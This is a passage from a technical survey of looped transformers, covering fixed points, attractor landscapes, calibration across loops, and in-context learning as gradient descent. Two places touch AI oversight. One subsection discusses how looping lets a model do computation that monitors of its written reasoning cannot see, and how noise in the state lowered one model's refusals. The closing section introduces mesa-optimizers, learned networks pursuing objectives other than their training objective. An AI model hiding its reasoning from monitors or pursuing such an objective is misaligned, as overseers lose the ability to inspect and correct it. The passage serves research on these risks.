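Overthinking can also affect individual answers when average accuracy hardly changes. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, Aviss (2026) added a recurrence to a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. In each layer, the recurrence mixes the previous token's state into the current token's state. The model can also run all 62 layers several times before writing a token, although its training approximated only one pass per token.

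The second pass changed the state considerably at the start of an answer. Aviss compared the 1,024 most active of the state's 5,376 coordinates after one pass with the 1,024 most active after two. At the first generated token, the two sets overlapped by 64% on average. Over the first ten tokens, most states barely changed even after four passes, but a minority changed sharply. The most likely next token changed at 12.0% of the positions with sharp changes, compared with 3.5% of the others.

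The extra passes turn some correct answers into wrong ones. Aviss trained a classifier to predict which correct answers will change, using the state at the first generated token, before the model has written any reasoning. Such a classifier could help decide how many passes to run.

The model's headline result is 61.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, compared with 46.0% for an otherwise identically trained model without the recurrence. But the 61.1% assumes an oracle that chooses the best number of passes, from one to four, for each question. With an oracle choosing the best attempt, a model that scored 46% on its first attempt and then made three random guesses among four options would score 77%. The 61.1% is therefore an upper limit on what good halting could achieve, and it does not show that extra passes improve answers.

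### When training with more loops makes a model worse

In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter programming model from scratch, each with a different number of loops. The four versions solved the following shares of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real software problems.

| Loops in training and use | Problems solved |
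|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% |
| 2 | 64.4% |
| 3 | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.4% |

Each model ran exactly as many loops as in training, so this is not overthinking in Bansal's sense. Still, the extra loops did not act as further refinement. In the four-loop model, the second and third updates each pointed partly against the previous one, with cosines of −0.72 and −0.46. The fourth update was more than twice as long as the third, so the state was not settling when the loop ended. Three updates are too few to tell whether the state would have alternated indefinitely.

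The architecture may be part of the cause. To compute loops for neighbouring tokens in parallel, the model gives each token its own embedding plus the previous token's state from the preceding loop, so no token directly receives its own earlier state. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that this offset does about the same harm in every loop, while the benefit of another loop shrinks. They report that the harm is 30 to 45 times the benefit, but they measure the harm as a distance between states and the benefit as a change in probabilities, so the ratio has no clear meaning. Training the same models without the offset would test the explanation directly.

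### Four attractor landscapes

*Equilibrium Reasoners* analyzes how a puzzle solver converges to wrong answers by looking at the attractors it has for a given puzzle. More iterations let a run get closer to the attractor it is already approaching, while a new starting state may lead to a different one. Whether more iterations or a new starting state helps depends on the attractor landscape.

| Attractors for the puzzle | More iterations | New starting states |
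|---|---|---|
| None decodes to the correct answer | No help | No help |
| Correct and wrong ones coexist | Help only runs approaching a correct one | Help most |
| A correct one attracts few states, or only weakly | Help runs that have come near it | Help, but may need many attempts |
| A correct one attracts almost every state | Help reliably | Add little |

Suppose a correct attractor captures 5% of starting states. With 128 independent starts, the chance that at least one run reaches it is 99.9%, but the model must still select that run. A majority vote would choose the answer of the attractor that captures the most starts. *Equilibrium Reasoners* also tests choosing the run with the smallest average fixed-point error over its last few iterations.

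The experiments used a network similar to TRM, the small recursive puzzle solver described in the previous section. Training with random starting states and a little noise at every iteration made correct attractors easier to reach. The tests used Sudoku-Extreme and 30 × 30 mazes with a single shortest path.

| Procedure | Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 16 iterations | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| With random starting states in training | 86.0% | 68.6% |
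| With random starting states and noise | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| The same model, 64 iterations | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| The same model, 64 iterations and 128 starts | 99.8% | 93.0% |

Most of the improvement on Sudoku came from extra computation at test time, while most of the improvement on mazes came from training. The maze result suggests that the baseline's correct attractors were missing or hard to reach. Trying new starting points helped only when each run had at least about four iterations.

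In a sample of 2,048 Sudoku puzzles, 15.7% were still unsolved after 16 iterations, 9.1% after 64, 5.4% after 256 and 3.9% after 1,024. Under the N⁻² law that Kim found in tiny decision networks, each fourfold increase in iterations would have cut failures by a factor of 16. The actual factors were between 1.4 and 1.7, so many of the remaining runs were probably stuck near wrong attractors rather than converging slowly.

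### How closely fixed-point error tracks mistakes

*Equilibrium Reasoners* varied the number of iterations and starting points and found that lower fixed-point error correlated closely with fewer mistakes, partly because extra computation reduced both. Using fixed-point error to pick the correct run among several on the same puzzle is a harder test. For the baseline, choosing the run with the smallest fixed-point error could do worse than a majority vote, because some runs had settled on wrong answers. After training with random starts and noise, choosing this way did as well as voting or better, because training had aligned the attractors with correct answers.

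The mathematics shows what a guarantee would require. Suppose that the update is a contraction with factor L near a fixed point z*. The distance from a state z to z* is then at most the fixed-point error divided by 1 − L. Suppose also that z* decodes to the correct answer. Let γ be the smallest lead, over all cells of the puzzle, of the correct symbol's score over its closest rival. Let G be the fastest rate at which any such lead can change as the state moves. The answer is certain to be correct if

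fixed-point error < (1 − L)γ/G.

With L = 0.9, γ = 2 and G = 1, the error must be below 0.2. But the argument holds only if z* gives the correct answer, and the error can be just as small near a wrong fixed point.

### Eight looped language models

The puzzle experiments do not show whether language models settle in the same way, or whether settling makes their predictions reliable. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) applied the same tests to eight models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. Five have no input injection: four versions of Ouro, two of them fine-tuned to write out their reasoning ("Thinking"), and LoopUS, a looped conversion of a Qwen3 model. The other three, Parcae, Huginn and a retrofitted OLMo, receive the input at every loop.

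In the table, a token counts as settled if the last steps of its state are less than a quarter as long as the first ones. It counts as decided after the first loop if its most likely prediction doesn't change in later loops. The ranges cover different sets of prompts.

| Model | Loops run | Settled | Decided after first loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 10–19% | 70–85% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 40–62% | 61–83% |
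| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 93–96% | 83–92% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 86–92% | 73–90% |
| LoopUS | 20 | 100% | 29–36% |
| Parcae | 8 | 100% | 85–90% |
| Huginn | 16 | 98–99% | 28–42% |
| Retrofitted OLMo | 16 | 100% | 83–93% |

The test of settling is looser than a fixed-point measurement. It compares the average step length in the last third of the run with that in the first third. If the nth step had length 1/n and the direction never changed, the ratio over 16 loops would be about 0.17 and the token would pass, even though its state would move without limit if the loops continued. A converging state can also fail the test. If each step were 0.9 times as long as the one before, the ratio would be 0.35.

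The same threshold is also harder to meet in a short run. If the steps shrink by a constant factor, a token passes in a 16-loop run when the factor is below 0.87, but in a 6-loop run only when it is below 0.71. Ouro-1.4B's last step was about half as long as its first, a factor of 0.84 per loop. It would have passed if its steps had kept shrinking at that rate for 16 loops. The 128-loop runs by Blayney and colleagues are better evidence that Ouro-1.4B really drifts, and their results for Huginn agree with the looser test.

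Ouro-2.6B shows why a short test can mislead. Almost all its tokens settled within six loops by this measure, but its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by a third between four and 16 loops.

### Early decisions

On average across the sets of prompts, six of the eight models reached their final prediction for at least three quarters of the answer tokens after one loop. Later loops mostly increased the models' confidence in those predictions. LoopUS reached its final prediction for 96% of tokens by the second loop, while Huginn needed 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%.

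Part of this difference comes from the size of a loop. One loop contains 24 or 48 layers in Ouro but four in Huginn, so Ouro's first loop can be as long as a pass through an ordinary transformer. Many tokens are also easy to predict from the text before them.

The models did not noticeably adapt to difficulty. The average number of times the most likely token changed varied by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems. Ouro and LoopUS each have a learned halting rule, but it fired 3 to 4 loops after the prediction had stopped changing in Ouro and almost 17 loops after in LoopUS.

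These figures do not show that the later loops could be left out. Olszowiec and colleagues always ran every loop, so each token could use the fully processed states of earlier tokens. Stopping early throughout a text would change those states too, and small errors might spread from token to token.

### Accuracy and calibration from loop to loop

The researchers compared the loops by how well each one predicts the next token of the prompt, where the correct token is known, and by calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time when it is 80% confident is overconfident by 0.1. The expected calibration error averages the absolute size of these gaps over groups of tokens with similar confidence.

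| Model | Accuracy: first, best and last loop | Calibration error: first and last loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.534, 0.605, 0.580 | 0.181, 0.087 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.484, 0.505, 0.463 | 0.132, 0.181 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.561, 0.604, 0.602 | 0.164, 0.080 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.476, 0.486, 0.452 | 0.136, 0.213 |
| LoopUS | 0.240, 0.421, 0.420 | 0.375, 0.096 |
| Parcae | 0.368, 0.404, 0.402 | 0.054, 0.060 |
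| Huginn | 0.454, 0.622, 0.620 | 0.117, 0.079 |
| Retrofitted OLMo | 0.437, 0.455, 0.453 | 0.086, 0.083 |

Ouro-1.4B was most accurate at the third or fourth loop. With two loops beyond training, its accuracy fell from 0.605 to 0.580, and its calibration error rose from a minimum of 0.057 to 0.087. The models with input injection improved and then levelled off, but none ran beyond its average training depth, so the comparison does not show how they would behave with extra loops.

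The Thinking models were less accurate and less well calibrated at the last loop than at the first. In the smaller one, the loops corrected 7.0% of the tokens and made 9.1% wrong. This might not make its answers worse, since predicting the words of a question is a different task from solving it. Fine-tuning for reasoning may have weakened the model's ability to predict the words without affecting its ability to solve the question.

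In all the models, some tokens were predicted correctly at an earlier loop but incorrectly at the last one. A majority vote over the loops never beat the best single loop. Choosing the right loop for each token would require another signal, such as a classifier trained for the purpose.

### Recovery from noise

Olszowiec and colleagues also added random noise to the state at the start of the loop and compared the answers with those produced without noise. Noise of the same size as the state hardly affected the quality of Ouro's answers. At twice that size, Ouro-1.4B still wrote mostly fluent text, but the share of requests it refused in the safety tests fell from 73% to 25%. At four times the size of the state, all five models without input injection produced broken or unrelated text. The three models with input injection had nearly the same rates of broken answers and refusals as without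 noise, even when the noise was 50 times the size of the state.

Ouro-1.4B refused less often, but few of the changed answers were harmful. Of the 73 relevant answers examined, all to requests it had previously refused, only 12 complied with the harmful request. Another 24 answered a harmless misreading of it, and 25 began to reason without reaching an answer.

The noise test was harder for models without input injection. Their starting state is the only copy of the prompt, so the noise damaged the prompt. Models with injection received the intact prompt at every loop, and the noise changed only a starting state that was already random. Adding noise to the encoded input as well would make the comparison fairer.

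The models with injection did not forget the noise completely either. Each model always chose its most likely token, so identical final states would have produced identical answers. But Huginn's answers with noise had a word similarity of only about 0.63 to those without it, where 1 means identical. Under the strongest noise, it lost 14 of its 90 original refusals and gained 15 new ones, so its overall refusal rate barely changed even though individual answers did. A tiny difference in the state can reverse a close choice between two words and change the rest of the text, so a more direct test would give both runs the same text and measure whether their states converge.

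### What written reasoning leaves out

Developers can look for signs of deception or dangerous plans by reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Olszowiec and colleagues cite two limits of this method. Turpin and colleagues found that written reasoning does not always reflect the computation that produced the answer, and Korbak and colleagues pointed out that monitors cannot read reasoning a model never writes down.

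Looping increases the amount of computation a model can do without writing it out as tokens. In an ordinary transformer, information moves up by at least one layer each time it passes from one token's hidden state to another's, so a calculation with more successive steps than the model has layers must pass through written tokens. Huginn has eight different layers, but with 32 loops it applies 132 layers before producing each token. In Aviss's model, each layer also receives its own state from the previous token, so a hidden chain of computation can grow with the length of the text. But each token mixes in only about 3% of the previous state, so the direct influence of any one state fades quickly.

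The measurements so far show little sign of long chains of hidden reasoning. Most models chose most of their tokens in the first loop, and writing out the reasoning still helped. A two-loop version of LoopCoder-v2 scored 35.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while one fine-tuned to write its reasoning first scored 62.3%. Hidden reasoning could still be happening, because later loops can change a token's state in ways that influence later tokens without changing the word the model writes.

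Looped models also give monitors extra evidence, because the model's own output layers can decode the state after every loop. This decoding yields only a next-token prediction and does not explain why the model made it.

### Checks for evaluators

A small fixed-point error shows that the state has settled, not that the answer is correct. An evaluator therefore needs several checks.

| Check | Warning sign | What a good result leaves open |
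|---|---|---|
| Measure accuracy and refusals at several loop counts, including some beyond training | Results peak and then fall | Individual answers may still change |
| Record the fixed-point error over a long run, comparing the same point in each loop | The error stays large or grows | The state may have settled on a wrong answer |
| Restart from different random states, if the model allows it | Runs give different answers | All runs may reach the same wrong answer |
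| Decode every loop and measure its calibration on known answers | Confidence rises while accuracy does not | The state may contain information that the output layers do not read |
| Add noise to the state and to the encoded input separately | Answers or refusals change | Deliberately chosen disturbances may do more damage than random ones |
| Keep the written reasoning fixed and vary the number of loops | The final answer changes | Hidden computation may affect other prompts |

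## Gradient descent inside the forward pass

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights. This in-context learning allows a more direct test of the iterative view. For a simple task, we can write down an algorithm that the layers might be running and compare it with the network step by step. With certain weights, a transformer performs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Small transformers trained on regression problems often learn these weights or ones close to them. Whether large language models do anything similar remains disputed.

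### A regression step made of attention

Suppose a prompt gives the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output at 3. We can fit the rule y = wx by minimizing

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

over the examples. Gradient descent with step size η adds η Σᵢ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ to w. Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, w takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The predictions at 3 are therefore 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, on the way to 6. The curvature of L is 1² + 2² = 5, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

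Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can take such a step if we remove the softmax, which leaves linear attention. Each example occupies one token (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query token starts as (3, 0). The keys and queries contain only the inputs x and the values only the labels y. With the right sign and scale, the layer computes

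yⱼ → yⱼ − η xⱼ Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ

for every token j, where the sum covers only the examples. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, which only rescales η.)

The attention layer subtracts from each label the change in prediction that the step would produce, and the weight w does not appear in this update. The query's entry accumulates the negative of the prediction. Ordinary gradient descent, by contrast, changes w and then recomputes the error on each example from its original label.

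| Layers applied | First example | Second example | Query token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, −5.25) | 5.25 |

Every layer uses the same weights, so this stack is also a looped transformer. In the second section's energy derivations, the token vectors themselves descend the energy, whereas here the loss belongs to a regression model that is only implicit in how the labels change.

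The loop stops changing once the remaining labels are zero, whatever number the query's entry holds. It therefore has a continuum of fixed points, and its Jacobian has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. This is the exceptional case in Labovich's theorem, and it lets a loop without input injection keep an answer that varies continuously with the prompt. However, later layers cannot correct a disturbance to the query's entry. If something added 1 to that entry after the first layer, the final prediction would be 5 instead of 6.

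In an ordinary prompt, inputs and outputs are separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on such prompts and found that its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two. The first layer had apparently learned to copy neighbouring tokens into a single token, which left only the second layer to perform the regression. An MLP before the attention layer can compute features of the inputs, so that the same kind of gradient step fits a nonlinear function.

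### What training finds

To test whether training produces weights like the hand-built ones, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs. Its predictions nearly matched those of a single gradient step of the best size. The trained weights were also close enough to the hand-built ones that, after a correction for scale, averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind cannot do better on this task than one such gradient step.

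When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a plain gradient step is not the best choice. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix A, which sets a different step length for each direction. In the first section's quadratic, with curvatures 1 and 10, an A that divides the steep component by 10 removes both errors in one step. Ahn and colleagues proved in 2023 that the best one-layer linear model takes one such step when the inputs follow a normal distribution. The best A is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Each prompt has a slightly different covariance, but the network must store a single A in its weights.

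*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to a linear attention layer that runs L times. It proves that, with the best weights, the layer performs L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, again with A close to the inverse covariance. It also proves that training gets close to these weights when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

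The theorem applies only to a restricted model in which Gatmiry and colleagues fix most entries of the weight matrices in advance, leaving only A and one vector u free. If u is zero, every choice of A gives some form of preconditioned gradient descent. The theorem thus identifies the best A and shows that u should be zero, but it does not show that training would pick gradient descent from a wide range of algorithms. The proof also requires extremely long prompts, with about 655 million examples each for ten-dimensional inputs and two loops. In experiments with five-dimensional inputs, however, training found nearly the predicted A even when a prompt had fewer than five examples.

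Von Oswald and colleagues trained two less restricted networks, one that applied the same linear attention layer twice and one with five different layers. Both outperformed the same number of plain gradient descent steps. Their behaviour closely matched that of GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also changes the inputs at every layer, replacing each x by x − γXXᵀx, where the columns of X are the example inputs. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions of highest curvature. With γ = 0.05, curvatures of 1 and 10 become about 0.9 and 2.5, so a single step size suits both much better.

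Fu and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers can learn to imitate Newton's method, which converges even faster. In the running example, Newton's method keeps an estimate m of the inverse curvature, 1/5, and at each step replaces m with m(2 − 5m). Starting from m = 0.1, the predictions are 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98, while gradient descent gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63. The first two predictions are identical, so distinguishing the methods requires comparing more than two steps.

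Transformers trained on other tasks learn other algorithms. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) shows that networks trained to find the directions in which data vary most learn the power method, the same repeated multiplication that STARS uses to estimate a spectral radius. Networks with normalization converge faster than those without it, in which each loop shrinks the error by a factor that further training cannot improve.

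### Prompts outside the training range

A step size stored in the weights works for some prompts and not others. If we multiply the inputs and labels in the running example by √5, the rule is still y = 2x, but the squares of the inputs now sum to 25. Each step of the same size then multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1 × 25 = −1.5. The predictions at x = 3 become 15, −7.5 and 26.25, alternating around the correct value of 6 and moving further away each time.

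Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on inputs between −1 and 1. When they tested it on inputs from a wider range, its loss rose steeply, as did the loss of a gradient step tuned to the original range. This shared failure is stronger evidence that the layer implements gradient descent than agreement on familiar prompts, because many good regression methods give similar answers on easy problems but fail differently on hard ones. The researchers also applied the layer repeatedly, although it was trained to run only once. When they damped both the layer and gradient descent by a factor of 0.75, the two losses fell together.

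For looped models, Gatmiry and colleagues prove how far a prompt's inputs can depart from the training distribution. The learned A is close to the inverse of the training covariance, so each loop multiplies the error in any direction by about 1 − c, where c is the prompt's covariance in that direction divided by the training covariance. The error shrinks only if c lies between 0 and 2, so the inputs can grow by a factor of at most √2 (about 1.4) before the guarantee fails. The condition applies to the covariance of the examples in the particular prompt, so a short prompt can break it by chance.

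In their experiment, models trained with two or five loops kept improving when they ran for many more, even on inputs with a different covariance. This supports the claim that the models learned a reusable step. However, the experiment does not test divergence. Gradient descent with the learned A would have diverged in any direction where the covariance more than doubled, so the new inputs presumably stayed below that limit.

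*Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested larger changes on a more realistic model. A single GPT-2 layer, with softmax attention, an MLP and input injection, was trained to solve 20-dimensional regression problems from 40 examples in 20 loops. With a twelfth of the parameters, it matched a 12-layer transformer. It handled uneven covariances better than the 12-layer model, but did worse when the test inputs were three times as large as in training. Tripling the inputs multiplies their covariance by 9, well past the limit of 2 for the linear models. But a larger error alone does not show that the predictions alternated and grew, as they do in the example.

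Even on familiar prompts, the fixed point of this loop only approximates the right answer. In a version of the task where most weights are zero, its error with 40 examples levelled off at about 0.0006, while exact least squares reached about 10⁻¹³. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model imitates an iterative algorithm on its training distribution and has not learned one that works for any input.

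A more direct test would compare the model's prediction after each loop with that of preconditioned gradient descent while varying the covariance. *Looped Transformers* (2026) proposes this comparison for both linear and softmax attention. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a classification task. The looped network closely followed normalized gradient descent, even on unfamiliar inputs. Normalized gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so every step is equally long regardless of how steep the loss is or how large the inputs are.

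In a second paper, *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024), Gatmiry and colleagues prove that for any L layers of restricted linear attention, whatever their weights, scaling a prompt by some factor between 1 and 36L² makes the prediction wrong by at least 25%. To handle curvatures ranging from 1 to κ, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to √κ.

Different weights in each layer can make the problem worse. Suppose we train a two-layer network only on prompts with curvature 1 or 8. It can use a step of 1 in one layer and 1/8 in the other, which leaves no error on either kind of prompt. But on a prompt with curvature 4.5, the two layers multiply the error by −3.5 and 0.44, so it grows by about half. A looped network has to use the same step size in every loop. The best compromise is 2/9, which multiplies the error by 7/9 at curvature 1, by −7/9 at curvature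 8, and by a factor of smaller magnitude in between, so more loops help on every prompt in the range.

Gatmiry and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They also trained networks on two, five or nine curvatures between 1 and 8 and tested them on nearby values. The looped networks were more robust every time, particularly when trained on only two curvatures.

These networks also have a reliable halting rule. If the examples follow a linear rule exactly, the prediction must be close to the correct output once the labels remaining in the example tokens are small enough. In the scaled example, the remaining labels grow by half at every step, so the failure is visible. In the puzzle solvers of the previous section, a small fixed-point error does not guarantee that the output is close to correct.

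### From regression to next-token prediction

Researchers trained the networks described so far on the same task they later tested, but language models learn to predict the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) applied this training objective to synthetic sequences of vectors in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. In the simplest task, a linear rule produces each vector from the one before, and every sequence has its own rule. Each pair of neighbouring vectors serves as a regression example for predicting the next vector. In one harder task, the network sees only part of the underlying state, and in another, the rule is nonlinear.

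Standard transformers with softmax attention, MLPs and normalization learned to build pairs of consecutive vectors. A linear probe, a linear map trained to read information from a network's activations, recovered the previous vector almost perfectly from the first layer's output. When the network saw only part of the state, the probe recovered several earlier vectors, which a regression would need in that case.

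The later layers don't seem to repeat the same gradient step. Tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones, so stacking ordinary steps gives a slower, biased algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues describe an alternative in which several layers first transform the query and a single step then computes the prediction. In the running example, the layers would divide the query 3 by the curvature 5 to get 0.6, and the single step would multiply this by Σxᵢyᵢ = 10 to get 6.

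Probes for the transformed query and for the next vector became more accurate with depth. Transformers with three and seven layers also made almost the same errors as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm, which the researchers had tuned for performance, not for resemblance to the networks. Similar errors are modest evidence, since any two methods that approach the least-squares solution will make them. The probe for the transformed query provides more specific evidence, and changing this quantity inside the network to check that the prediction changes as expected would provide stronger evidence still.

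Stronger evidence comes from a mistake that the trained networks share with least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the networks ordinary regression prompts, which list an input, its label, the next input and so on. The networks pair all neighbours, so they also treat each label and the following input as an example. The sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, 3 contains the false examples (2, 2) and (4, 3), and least squares on all four pairs predicts 3.12 instead of the correct 6. With many random examples, the false pairs tend to cancel out. As the prompt grew longer, the networks' error rose briefly and then fell, and least squares on the same overlapping pairs behaved similarly.

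Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, asked when next-token training provably produces a layer that takes a gradient step. They studied one linear attention layer whose tokens already contain the current and the previous vector. Each sequence is generated by repeatedly multiplying every coordinate by its own fixed complex number of modulus 1. They prove that training converges to a layer that takes exactly one gradient step if the first vector's coordinates are independent, with mean zero and finite moments, though a somewhat weaker condition is enough. The proof also assumes that training starts from a particular diagonal arrangement of weights. For other distributions of the first vector, the trained layer generally does not take a plain gradient step.

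Even when the layer does take the gradient step, it cannot recover the rule if the first vector follows a normal distribution. For example, in a sequence with one coordinate, all entries have the same size |x|, and one step from zero gives c|x|² times the correct next entry, where c depends on the weights. The prediction is right only if c|x|² = 1, and no single c can satisfy this for sequences with different |x|.

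### Solving the regression inside the layer

If attention layers spend their depth approximating a least-squares solution, a layer that computes the solution exactly should do better. Von Oswald and colleagues built such a mesa-layer. For keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, it finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ)

over the tokens so far, and outputs Φq for the current query q. The second term keeps Φ small. In the running example, with 1/λ = 0.1, the layer predicts 3 × 10/(5 + 0.1), or 5.88. After we scale the inputs and labels by √5, it predicts 5.98, so it does not diverge as a fixed step size does.

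On the simplest sequences, one mesa-layer beat six layers of linear attention. On all three tasks, the best model was one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer, which beat a seven-layer transformer. These results show that least squares suits the tasks, as expected when linear rules generate the data. They support the claim about ordinary transformers only indirectly, in that those transformers' errors approach the mesa-layer's as they get deeper.

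The original mesa-layer had to process a sequence one token at a time, which made training slow. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, redesigned it for language models. The new layer keeps two matrices, which it updates with every token:

G_next = γG + βvkᵀ

H_next = γH + βkkᵀ

γ controls how much the layer forgets, and β controls how strongly it stores the new pair. Both lie between 0 and 1. The output is G(H + Λ)⁻¹q, where Λ is a fixed diagonal matrix that has the same role as 1/λ.

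MesaNet avoids computing the inverse by solving (H + Λ)q* = q with the conjugate gradient method. This method calculates each step length from the data and chooses directions so that no step undoes the progress of earlier ones. It would solve the two-curvature quadratic from the first section in two steps. The solver can use a different number of steps for each token by stopping when the remaining error is small, as in a deep equilibrium model. Unlike a deep equilibrium model's equation, MesaNet's is linear and always has exactly one solution. With zero steps, the layer reduces to linear attention with forgetting.

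Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters on text. At every size, the MesaNets had lower validation perplexity than transformers and several recurrent models with the same overall design. One of these was DeltaNet, which takes a single gradient step on the newest key and value instead of fitting all the keys and values so far, as MesaNet does.

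MesaNet and the other recurrent models predict early tokens in a text especially well, while transformers do better on later ones. MesaNet beat the other recurrent models on tests of in-context learning and recall, but transformers were still better at recall. This is probably because G and H stay the same size however long the text is, while a transformer stores every key and value. MesaNet also needs extra computation to solve the equation, roughly in proportion to the number of conjugate gradient steps.

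These results suggest that regression on earlier tokens helps predict text. They are not evidence that ordinary language models have learned to do it, because MesaNet has the solver built in.

### Searching pretrained language models

Dai and colleagues made the strongest claim about language models in 2023, when they argued that examples in a prompt affect a model much as fine-tuning on them would. This goes further than the construction above, in which attention fits a small implicit model, because fine-tuning changes the model's own weights. They compared how prompting with examples and fine-tuning changed attention in GPT-style models and reported that the changes were similar.

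Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with models of 1.3 billion parameters in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. They found a problem with how Dai and colleagues had measured similarity. Dai and colleagues normalized each attention output before calculating how much it changed, which can give two unrelated random changes a cosine similarity of 0.25.

The comparison also lacked a baseline. Deutch and colleagues applied both procedures to untrained models, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt. Without the normalization, the similarity in attention outputs averages about 0.09 over five datasets for both trained and untrained models. A second measure, based on attention weights, averages 0.22 for trained models and 0.15 for untrained ones, though trained models do not score higher on every dataset.

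Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model processes a prompt, each layer can depend only on the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient for each layer also depends on the layers after it. They therefore tried a version of fine-tuning in which each layer learns from its own prediction, read out as in the logit lens. Across six datasets, this raised the average similarity in attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and in attention weights from 0.27 to 0.34. The scores are still low, but given the improvement, a weaker correspondence than the one Dai and colleagues proposed remains possible.

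Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in the language model LLaMa-7B. On a news classification task with eight examples, they changed the order of the examples ten times. The model's output probabilities varied much more when the examples were in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Gradient descent on a whole batch ignores order, and even methods that process examples one at a time were less sensitive to it than in-context learning.

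This rules out an equivalence with batch gradient descent, but not every algorithm built from gradient steps. In a stack of causal layers, each example can use only itself and earlier examples, so order can matter. If the running example had the inconsistent pairs (1, 2) and (2, 2), two such layers would predict 2.82 at 3 with the examples in that order and 2.94 with the order reversed. It is unknown whether this effect could be as large as LLaMa-7B's sensitivity to order.

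Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely tokens after each procedure. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed these tokens less than switching to fine-tuning did. This held when they fine-tuned the whole model and when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of one layer, where an implicit regression model might be. They acknowledge that they could not search every subset of the weights. Fine-tuning also ran for 200 passes over the examples, far more steps than a forward pass has layers, so some of the difference may come from overfitting.

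Their third argument is that the hand-built key and query matrices are almost all zeros, while those of LLaMa-7B are not. This is weak evidence, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream could fill the hand-built matrices with nonzero numbers without changing the algorithm.

The models may be recognizing a familiar task instead of learning a new one. Fine-tuning LLaMa-7B on eight examples gave accuracies of 36–49% on four datasets, and the model usually did better with the examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning needed 512 examples to reach 65–75%. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model uses the prompt to identify the task and then relies on what it has already learned. *Learning without training* (2025) cites a 2022 experiment that supports this. Replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones did not dramatically reduce performance, whereas a regression on the examples would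 have fitted the random labels.

Copying is another possible mechanism. An induction head is a pair of attention layers that finds earlier tokens similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed them. Von Oswald and colleagues show that copying works poorly on high-dimensional continuous vectors, where close matches are rare. Exact repetitions are common in text, so copying is more useful in a language model than in the small networks.

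The regression construction suggests a way to distinguish gradient descent from copying. If layers perform gradient steps, information about each example's label should shrink from layer to layer as the prediction forms, and restoring the original label midway should make later layers count that example again. Copying requires the label to stay intact until the model uses it. Researchers could look for this difference in a pretrained model without guessing which weights fine-tuning should change.

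## What iterative layers imply about mesa-optimizers

A network that takes gradient steps on the examples in its prompt runs an optimization algorithm that nobody programmed into it. Von Oswald and colleagues call this mesa-optimization. The term comes from AI safety research, where it refers to the more specific worry that a trained network might pursue a different objective from the one its developers used in training.

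Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses is the mesa-objective.

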